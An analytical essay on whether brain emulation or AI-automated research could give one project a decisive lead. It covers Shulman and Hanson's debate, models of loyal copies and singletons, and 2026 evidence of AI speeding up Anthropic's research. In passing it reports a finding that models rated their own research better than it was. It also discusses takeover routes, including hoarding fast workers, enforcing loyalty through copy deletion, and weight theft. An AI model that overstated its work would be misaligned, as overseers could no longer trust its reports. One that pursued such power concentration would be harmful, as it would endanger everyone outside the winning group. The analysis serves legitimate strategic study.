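### Copying the engineers

Shulman's reply, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", argues that once an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one, the leading project no longer needs to hire anyone. It can copy its own engineers, who already know the design, run them fast while they study whatever they don't know, and then copy them again once they have learned it. Only the number of computers limits its workforce. A project that got this far with a few thousand people of varying ability could now have millions of copies of the best of them.

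At the thousandfold speedup Shulman mentions, a one-year lead amounts to a thousand subjective years. In the earlier model of a head start, *d* is one research-year and the follower's speed *F* is 1, so the capability gap in research-years equals the leader's speed *L*. Slow experiments would normally keep *L* far below a thousand, but they might hold back emulation research less than most fields. The typical experiment is to run a modified emulation and see whether it stays sane, and an emulation at a thousand times human speed lives through a year of testing in nine hours. New brain scans and new chips would still take as long as they do now.

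In the comments, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine a researcher who studies for a hundred years in eight hours and then splits into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. In a month, the copies would do about 83 million years of work, although no series of steps that had to be done in order could take more than 83 years. Shulman thought the copies could write a superhuman AI from scratch. If he is right, digital humans would soon lead to something more powerful, and the project that had them first would probably build it first.

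All this requires secrecy. Shulman notes that organisations often keep technical secrets for a few months, which is a long time at these speeds. The leader could also earn money without releasing any emulations. Its workers could produce books, music and computer games, which an ordinary company could sell online without revealing who made them. Hanson replied that he had never denied that people can keep secrets, and had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. But humans leaked very little to chimpanzees, so a project could leak far more and still keep its most important secret for a year.

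Emulation also allows a new and very damaging kind of leak. A thief who copied one emulated engineer would get both the leading project's expertise and a worker able to apply it, whereas the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project could pass on only information. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) expects people in such a world to be obsessed with preventing mind theft. The leader could reduce the danger by selling only what its emulations produce, but running copies on rented computers in several countries would increase it.

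### Solving Shulman's model

Shulman describes the leader's progress with three quantities. The stock of research already done is *s*, in researcher-years. The project's hardware is *h*, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore does *h* × *e* researcher-years of work per year, and *e* rises as research improves the software:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

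He treats *h* as fixed in the short run. He doesn't solve the equation, and one reader commented on the original post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, to ask whether somebody could explain the passage using equations.

Whether the first project would pull ahead depends on how much research improves efficiency. Let *a* be a constant and *s*₀ the amount of research already done at the start. To give a sense of the timescale, suppose the project has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and has the hardware to run 10,000 emulated researchers at human speed. They would do as much research in a year as the project had done before.

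| Efficiency | Solution | First three doublings of *e* | With ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = *a*√*s* | *s* = (√*s*₀ + *aht*/2)² | 2, 4 and 8 years | 10, 21 and 42 weeks |
| *e* = *as* | *s* = *s*₀ exp(*aht*) | 8.3 months each | 25 days each |
| *e* = *as*² | *s* = *s*₀/(1 − *ahs*₀*t*) | 3.5, 2.5 and 1.8 months | 11, 8 and 5 days |

In the top row, progress slows because each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The middle row shows ordinary exponential growth. In the bottom row, the doublings come faster until the curve becomes vertical, after one year with the original hardware and about five weeks with ten times as much.

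Shulman says that steady doubling requires "a very specific function" for each value of *h*, and that ten times more hardware would bring an immediate explosion. The equation doesn't support this. If *e* is proportional to *s*, growth is a steady doubling whatever the hardware, and ten times the hardware only cuts the doubling time to a tenth. In the other rows too, extra hardware can't turn slowing growth into an explosion, because *h* multiplies the whole right-hand side and so only makes the same growth happen faster.

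He may have meant doubling at a particular pace, such as once every two years. In that case each value of *h* does need its own function. A project with ten times the hardware would then double every ten weeks, which rivals working at human speed might well call an explosion.

For the same reason, he is also wrong to think that diminishing returns might use up the gains of a project with little hardware but not those of a project with a lot. In his equation, diminishing returns are part of *e*(*s*), which doesn't depend on *h*. If the software can never become more than a thousand times as efficient, a project with more hardware reaches that limit sooner.

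Shulman's conclusion is easier to defend if the leader also spends its income on computers, so that *h* rises with √*s* too. Growth in the top row then becomes steady doubling, because the two square roots multiply to give *s*. Shulman describes the leader using its income to pay for more research, so this may be closer to what he had in mind than the equation he wrote.

The equation also leaves out duplicated work, which Ord's analysis covered with the exponent λ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allows for it too, in a model where progress accelerates only if a parameter *r* is greater than 1. In Shulman's model, that threshold is the middle row of the table. If ten times as many researchers did only about three times as much useful work, ten times the hardware would speed up progress about threefold. The leader could avoid part of that loss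 by running fewer copies at higher speed.

### Whether rivals could buy the same research

Hanson thought Shulman's argument rested on a basic economic confusion. He argued that a project that makes digital humans cheaply has a valuable product and so becomes rich, but anyone who is rich can pay for research. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research done. Hanson told him to review *opportunity cost*, which is what you give up by using something yourself.

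Suppose an emulated engineer costs the leader $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $100 an hour for its work. If the leader uses the engineer for its own research, it gives up that $100 of income, so the hour effectively costs it the same $100 that a rival would pay to rent the engineer. Hanson added that if buying from yourself at wholesale prices were a big advantage, firms would combine into conglomerates to get it. Conglomerates usually do better after they split up.

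This is right about a leader that rents out its engineers, because everyone can then rent fast workers and P4 comes true. But a leader that keeps its engineers to itself gives up only the income, and its rival can't get them at any price. A race depends on how much research each side does, whatever it costs them. The price of $100 also wouldn't last, because nobody could rent out a million engineers at that rate. The income the leader gives up by keeping the last few hundred thousand might therefore be close to the $10 each costs to run.

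Miller also objected that a follower can make up for worse technology by spending more. The leader can do more with each dollar, but investors will give the follower as much money as it wants if they expect it to make a profit in the long run. If extra money sped up emulation research tenfold, as Tomasik guessed it could for AI research, the follower would close a one-year lag in about five weeks, but a gap of a thousand research-years would shrink to a hundred, which is still very large.

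Shulman replied that investors lend only if they expect someone to enforce the contract. If the borrower might soon be more powerful than any court, investors would have to trust it to repay them. Asking for the money could also alert a government, which might seize the project. The same risks give the leading project a reason not to sell emulations. Once it releases one, it may lose control of the design, and the profits are worth little if the economic system that gives them value is about to break down. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands.

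Hanson thought this argument assumed that everyone was preparing for total war, and he parodied it as a paranoid rant. He said that war is rare and that emulation is no more likely to cause one than other technologies that let some producers undercut others. Nuclear weapons are different, he said, because they are useful only for war.

The two disagree mainly about whether the leader will live under laws it can trust. A leader that can trust the law will probably sell, and its advantage will spread, while one that can't will hoard, which gives everyone else a reason to distrust the law as well. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports Shulman on one point, since a government did step in at very short notice, but it restricted the company's models and didn't take them over.

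### Which technology arrives last

In Shulman's scenario, the leading project needs a lot of hardware soon after emulation first works. Whether it can get that much depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last. In his 2012 talk, Hanson lists three: fast parallel computers, a way to scan a brain in fine detail, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

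Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised their conclusions in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If computing power is the last thing to arrive, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies or higher speed, and progress will depend on how fast hardware improves. If the software arrives last, hardware will have become cheaper in the meantime, and the makers can run a great many copies, or a few very fast ones, as soon as the software works. This surplus of computing power is called a *hardware overhang*, and Sandberg says it applies to brain emulation as well.

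He concludes that an early takeoff would be fairly gradual, while a late one would be sharp and give the first mover strong advantages. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth, which is roughly what Tomasik expected. Tomasik can reply that the software will arrive in stages, and that each partial version would use the hardware available at the time. This is less convincing for emulation, because a brain model that is nine-tenths complete might not be able to do any human job.

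In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how likely each order is. He generated 100,000 scenarios with random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, the project's budget (from $1 million to $1 billion), future computer prices, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. He also ran the model with older data on computer prices.

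| Last to arrive | Share of scenarios | With the older data | Likely character of the arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning from emulations of smaller animals |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Perhaps many copies of very few people |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Sudden, perhaps after a long time without visible progress |

In the main version, half of the scenarios that ever succeed do so before 2064, and only 2.4 per cent before 2040. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses. The shares also change a lot with the price data, so they don't show which technology is most likely to come last.

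Sandberg estimates the overhang by counting how many emulations a million dollars would run when the technology arrives. If computing power comes last, the answer is at most one, so a project with a billion dollars could run at most a thousand digital humans at human speed, or one at a thousand times that speed. When another technology comes last, the number is often much larger. If it were a thousand, the same billion would pay for a million digital humans at human speed, or a thousand at a thousand times that speed. Some scenarios give billions of emulations or more per million dollars, but Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take them. Electricity might limit the leader in any case. In most scenarios an emulation uses much more energy than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the whole world now generates.

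Hanson's *Computing Cost Floor Soon* criticises an earlier version of the model for assuming that the price of computing will soon reach a permanent floor. Without that floor, computing power would less often be the last requirement met, and an abrupt arrival would be more likely.

An overhang also helps followers, though. If neuroscience is the last piece, everyone else already owns the computers and lacks only the knowledge, so a single leak would let them run fast minds almost at once. If computing power is the last piece, a leaked design is of little use to anyone who can't afford the machines. So an overhang makes the change faster, but whether it stays within one project depends almost entirely on secrecy.

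### Whether copies stay loyal

Tomasik's argument seems stronger if the technology spreads and many owners come to have many digital humans, because no single owner would then have the speed advantage. But the argument also depends on the owners remaining rivals, and digital humans might make it easier for one owner to absorb or conquer the others.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group. Their advantage comes from being able to copy and delete members freely. A superorganism could save a worker's state when the worker was rested and at their best, start a copy from it for every short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. It could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best graduates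 and delete the rest.

The same technique could keep the workers loyal. The group would thoroughly test copies of a candidate, by staging situations and inspecting the software, and save one it trusted. Later copies would start with the same loyalties, and the group would replace them before experience changed those loyalties. Shulman thinks there are already people who would accept this. Some believe that a copy of them would be them, so deletion would mean losing only a few hours of memory. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might value a cause more than their lives, as some soldiers do.

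Hanson doubted this in 2008. He argued that a company would choose people to emulate for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He reminded Shulman that twins fight and ideological movements split into factions. He also thought learning to change human nature substantially would take some time.

The twins are a weak comparison because, unlike copies, they can't be restored to an earlier state. Copies are also more likely than separate people to be all trustworthy or all untrustworthy. If one person in a hundred is a potential traitor, a billion different people include about ten million of them. A billion fresh copies of one person are probably all trustworthy, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they are all potential traitors. Careful testing can reduce that chance, but if the tests miss something, the whole workforce may defect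 together.

Hanson's argument is stronger for work that takes a long time. Workers who return to a saved state every week forget what they learned that week. This doesn't matter much for plumbing or guard duty, but a project that hopes to fit a thousand subjective years of thought into one calendar year needs minds that accumulate knowledge, and nobody knows what a thousand years of experience would do to a person's loyalties. Shulman suggests saving new states after each stage of learning and testing them again. That might work, but the older copies doing the testing would understand less and less of what the newer ones knew. The leading project may have to choose between using its full speed and being sure its staff are loyal.

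Hanson describes a world of digital humans in which no single group dominates. In his 2012 talk, he supposes that a few hundred people, chosen from seven billion, become the originals of most of the population. Copies of the same person form clans, which might share legal responsibility for what their members do. He estimates that the richest individual would own about 3 per cent of everything, compared with 0.02 per cent in 2012. But he chose to describe a competitive economy with little regulation after the transition had settled down, and he said he wasn't ruling out concentrations of power. His estimate is therefore of how unequal the world might be if no group dominated, and isn't evidence that none would.

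Shulman thinks that world contains a contradiction. In another post from the 2008 debate, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", he imagines millions of copies of a programmer named Alice running on one company's computers. When a new programming language replaces the one they know, copies of a man named Bob can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for the computers they run on, so the company will delete them. They might resist, perhaps with help from others who expect the same fate, and the owners of capital may then lose everything. If they accept deletion instead, their owners must have extraordinary control over them, and anyone with that much control could use an equally obedient population to take over the world.

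The second half of this argument doesn't necessarily follow. People today accept bankruptcy, and eviction by many different landlords, without being willing to conquer the world for any of them. The Alices might likewise obey a legal system that no single owner controls. Hanson also suggests a gentler outcome, in which emulations that are no longer useful retire at a thousandth of their former speed. A million retired Alices would then cost no more to run than a thousand working ones, so keeping the peace might cost little. Shulman's dilemma is strongest where the law is already weak, as he expected it to be during the race to build the first emulation.

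### The long run

Loyal copies would also make it possible to run very large organisations. Firms stop growing partly because people pursue their own interests, and managers have to spend more and more effort watching and persuading them. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that a company staffed by AIs that all want what the chief executive wants would avoid almost all of this effort, and could then take over much larger parts of the economy. Some countries might foresee this, put all their productive resources under copies of one AI, and outcompete those that refused. Dai sees no efficiency reason why one AI shouldn't control everything.

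Digital humans would bring some of these savings even without perfect loyalty. Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which each boss has four direct subordinates. One person running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 managers, which would eliminate the meetings between them.

Shared aims don't remove every disadvantage of size. A million copies who want the same thing must still find out what the others know and decide whose plan is better, and a single owner has nobody else to imitate when its own plan is bad. More importantly, any owner of loyal copies can benefit from their shared aims in the same way. Dai's argument gives a reason to expect fewer powers over time, but the one that remains need not be the first mover.

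Competition between countries could have the same effect. Shulman suggests that economies of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overtake one that banned them. The country with superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Two countries might each be able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. A superorganism might accept that loss, which would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, because it could regard it as a temporary shortage of hardware.

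Shulman also describes a peaceful route to a singleton. Rival superorganisms could staff joint inspection teams with copies of members from each side. The teams could look at everything, send out only short public messages, and then revert to a state saved before the inspection, so that no inspector could carry secrets home. This might make it possible to enforce treaties that are impossible today because no country will let foreign inspectors in everywhere. Such an agreement could grow to cover the whole world by adding members. Shulman thinks digital humans would have a strong motive to try this, because unrestrained competition among them could eventually destroy everything they value.

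In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik reaches a similar view by a more general argument. He says several systems of comparable ability might keep a balance of power "at least for a while", but the world will probably end up with a singleton at some point because a singleton is stable and competition isn't. He argues that a ruler with reprogrammable servants could lose power only to an outside enemy, though he allows that a singleton formed by agreement among factions might break up again.

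The reasoning assumes that a singleton, once formed, never ends, so even a small recurring chance of one forming adds up. If a plural world had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a singleton each year, a singleton would be more likely than not after 69 years. In a society running a thousand times faster than ours, with the same chance per subjective year, that would take 25 days of our time. The conclusion depends on the chance not shrinking. If competitors become better at balancing one another as they gain experience, a plural world could last indefinitely.

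This is consistent with Tomasik's reply to the argument from speed, but it makes the reply less reassuring. In a digital society, "for a while" might mean many subjective centuries but less than one calendar year.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It counts a model as an emulation only if the model produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would either recall the memory or say that it couldn't.

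A *connectome* is the wiring diagram of a brain. Researchers have complete connectomes for a small worm and the fruit fly. In mice, the largest piece they have reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the brain. People fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

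The cost of mapping neurons has dropped sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could map all 70 million neurons of a mouse in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. Human neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the real cost would probably be higher.

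A brain map shows which cells connect but doesn't fully show how they behave. To learn that, researchers record living brains, but they have not yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers will therefore have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

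Computing power is closer to sufficient, at least for simple models of neurons. By the same report's estimates, a model of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory, which would fill four to seven of the best current AI chips. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need between 4,500 and 9,000 chips, although connecting them fast enough is a serious problem. Large AI companies already own far more chips than that. If simple neuron models are good enough, neuroscience or scanning will probably arrive last, and the first human emulation will come with a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than it needs to run. If an emulation has to include individual molecules, computing power could still arrive last.

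Work on emulating fly brains progressed rapidly in 2026. In March, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain model came from research others had already published. In September, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reported the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games such as *Doom*.

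Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, states that nobody has uploaded a fly and explains why these demonstrations are much less impressive than they look. Most of those he could check don't include a full loop from the fly's senses to its movements. The model that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was trained so heavily on a single track that it made little use of visual input and couldn't play other tracks.

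The episode fits Hanson's expectation that information will leak. Google and its partners spent a decade on the map and then gave it away, and people outside the project were building on it the same week. But a fly's brain has no commercial value, so the openness of a few hundred scientists is weak evidence of how a company would behave if it were about to own the first digital engineer.

Asimov Press and *How far are we from a human brain simulation?*, from the Allen Institute, both expect a human emulation in the next few decades. By then AI may have changed the world several times over. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, asks whether emulations could arrive early enough to make the development of superintelligence safer. P4 has the same timing problem. Unless neuroscience speeds up greatly, society will have to keep pace with the first AI project without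 digital humans. AI researchers that think much faster than people might speed it up enough, but the first AI project is the most likely to have them first.

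## How widely the speedup is shared among AI projects in 2026

Tomasik also claimed that any rival with enough money and technical skill could multiply its research as the leader does, provided it was not too far behind. By late 2026, AI was measurably speeding up AI research in at least one company, so we can compare this claim with evidence. In the model of a head start, the claim concerns *d*, the research a follower still has to do to reach the threshold (which here can be the leader's present level), and *F*, the follower's speed until then. Comparisons of released models give a reasonable idea of *d*, but *F* is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens inside companies.

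### How far behind the followers are

The three leading companies are close together. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in January 2026, OpenAI's best model came first, with Anthropic's and Google's close behind. In November the same companies held the top three places in a different order, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Less than two weeks before Fable 5.2 came out, Google had taken first place with a model that only selected users could try. The index combines scores on a set of tests, so it can't show which company has the best model in its laboratory. But if the lead can change that quickly, the models these companies sell are probably only weeks apart.

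Most other developers are further behind. The gap is easiest to measure for makers of *open-weight* models. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the models on their own machines. *Closed* models such as Claude stay on their owners' servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the two kinds on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, because later versions use different tests. According to Headtopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary of a story on the Japanese site Gigazine, he counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the earliest closed model on public sale that scored at least as well.

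When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with a score of 337 against 368 for Fable 5.2, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears, so the same model can be two or three months behind depending on the date. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

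yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes a similar comparison for 324 open models. The lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since narrowed to between two and three and a half. These lags look backwards, since they count from the date when the leader was where the follower is now. The calendar lag in the model looks forwards instead. The two are equal only if the follower covers that distance as fast as the leader did.

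Other measures of general ability give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

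That forecast depends on a small difference between two uncertain trends. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites METR's figure for AI models generally, a doubling about every four months. If closed models improve at that rate, open ones are barely gaining on them. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

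The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

Public benchmarks probably make followers look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to well-known questions and those questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. It finds a lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. If the same ratio applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its three-month lag would become five and a half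 months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi makes a similar correction by judgement for Moonshot's previous model, putting it at least four months behind and more likely six.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* is more pessimistic about the followers. It estimates that they usually trail the leaders by 6 to 18 months and expects the gap to grow, because many of the leading companies' recent improvements don't show up on public benchmarks. It also calls open developers' progress remarkable given their much smaller budgets.

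### How progress reaches the followers

Open weights are a form of spillover. Any group with enough chips can download the best open model and have something about as good as the public leader of a few months earlier, without doing any of the research. This limits how far behind a capable newcomer has to start. But the newcomer does not get the methods needed to train the next model unless the developer publishes those too. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for the training data.

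Publishing methods also helps followers, but the leaders can decide how much to publish. When Anthropic removed material from METR's report on its research, its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. Removing the details limits spillover, but his explanation supports Tomasik. If Anthropic thinks rivals could speed up by reading how it did so, the speedup must depend at least partly on knowledge that others could use.

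A follower can also use *distillation*, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, and it works even if the stronger model's owner publishes nothing. thezvi believes that distillation from Claude, probably from Fable, explains part of Kimi K3's success, but nowhere near all of it. Anthropic had sold Fable 5 for less than five weeks in total when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, which suggests that distillation can be very quick.

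@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that within a week of Kimi K3's appearance, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Developers usually treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because it is unclear how copyright applies to models. To stop it completely, they would have to give up selling the model and the income it brings.

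According to Interconnects, distillation improves quality only a little. It also depends on access to the leader's model, so a follower can't use it to copy a model the leader keeps to itself. Distillation therefore works best while the leader is behaving like an ordinary company, and worst in the situation P3 is about.

A researcher who leaves for a rival knows which ideas worked and which expensive ones failed, and can save the new employer months of experiments. Such moves may spread less knowledge as AI does more of the research, because some of what a project learns may then exist only in the records of its own models and would not leave with departing staff.

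Stealing the leader's newest weights would help a follower much more suddenly, giving it the leader's current ability to do research as soon as the model was running. The weights of Kimi K3, a very large model, take up about 1.56 terabytes and would fit on one portable drive. But the thief would still need the chips to run the stolen model, and would begin to fall behind again when the leader finished its next one.

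### What METR found inside Anthropic

All of the lags above compare released models. Finding out whether a leader's research is speeding up requires looking inside the company. METR did this at Anthropic, at the company's invitation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access. METR saw test scores of unreleased models, past data on the efficiency of training, figures on computing power, counts of code, and internal surveys of how much AI was helping. It also interviewed about 15 key members of staff on an agreed range of topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused information that it considered too sensitive.

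Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the report. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies it assesses give it access and free use of their models.

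METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The strongest evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

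METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that share very uncertain and thought other causes had been important in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely made fully independent contributions. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

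The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

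Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the size of that second effect. If research staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would speed up only about 1.75 times, since it also depends on computing power. A simple rule that fits this pair of numbers is

pace of progress = (speed of research work)^0.4.

Under this rule, a 12-fold increase in individual productivity would make progress 2.7 times as fast. METR estimates AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7, which implies that individual productivity rose a little less than fourfold. The staff may therefore have overestimated their gains by a factor of three, which is easy to do when the work that AI speeds up most is also the most visible.

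Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives a lower estimate, based on Anthropic's report that it was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers at least twice as productive. By the rule above, a doubling would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about code quality is strong. Demirer and colleagues found that a huge increase in code led to only a modest rise in releases.

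METR's estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI improves fastest at those, so the estimate may exaggerate the overall gain in research ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But some growth rates were still rising when METR left, and automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but it was not confident about this, and it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

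Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. But Anthropic's interest in redacting was to protect its methods, and it let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called in September for slower progress. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. So there is little sign that the redactions were meant to make the company look slower than it was.

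Anthropic had published a different measure in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution because Owen and Bye found that models presented their own research as better than it was.

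Even taken at face value, the 26 per cent figure is Claude's share of the work, not a measure of speedup. If Claude finished its share instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. Most of the acceleration must therefore come from Claude's help with work led by people, as the staff told METR. The trend is more striking than the level. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation possible by the end of that year.

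Claude would need, among other things, to be good at choosing what to do next. Anthropic tested this at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

### Whether Anthropic's rivals have the same speedup

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's published figures measure how often its agents succeed at research tasks. Those success rates can't be converted into a pace of progress without knowing how much of the research consists of such tasks. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Without similar assessments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nobody outside those companies can be sure whether Anthropic's acceleration is unique.

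The rankings give some indirect evidence that the speedup is shared. Suppose the three companies were level in January 2026, and over the next ten months Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate while the others stayed at the old rate. Anthropic would have gained a lead of 0.9 × 10, or nine months of progress at the old rate. At its new speed, it covers that distance in a little under five months, so in November the others' best models should have looked like Anthropic's models from June. But Google held first place at the end of October, so the other two companies probably sped up too, or got much of the benefit of Anthropic's progress through spillover.

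This test may miss gains that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's figure of 1.9 includes unreleased models, while an earlier estimate by Anthropic, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. With 1.7, the others should still have been about four months behind. But thezvi points out that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in the rate of progress, can explain the data on public models. The acceleration surprised METR's team. If outsiders couldn't see it clearly in Anthropic's released models, they might also be unable to tell from OpenAI's and Google's models whether those companies had accelerated.

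### Models that rivals cannot use

Because Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer systems, Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. It did not sell a model of the same class to the public until 9 June. For about two months, rivals could neither rent nor distil such a model, while Anthropic could use it in research. Raschka's method counts only closed models on public sale, so it leaves out leads of this kind.

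Anthropic had more unreleased models in the autumn. The Indian Express lists three that METR was allowed to mention, known as Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, at least three months later. A rival that had just matched Anthropic's best public model could still have been three months or more behind the company's researchers.

Followers have unreleased models too, so only the difference between their release delays and the leader's matters. Open developers sometimes announce a model long before they release its weights. Meta took 96 days to release the weights of Llama 3.1 after announcing it, according to @IT. Raschka counts from the release of the weights, which in such cases makes the developer look further behind than it was. But for a company that depends on downloading other people's models, the release date is the one that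 matters.

### The same model with fewer chips

These lags don't account for how many chips a follower has. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla lists a configuration with 64 or more. Mozilla says the model is open but most people who have it can't run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below.

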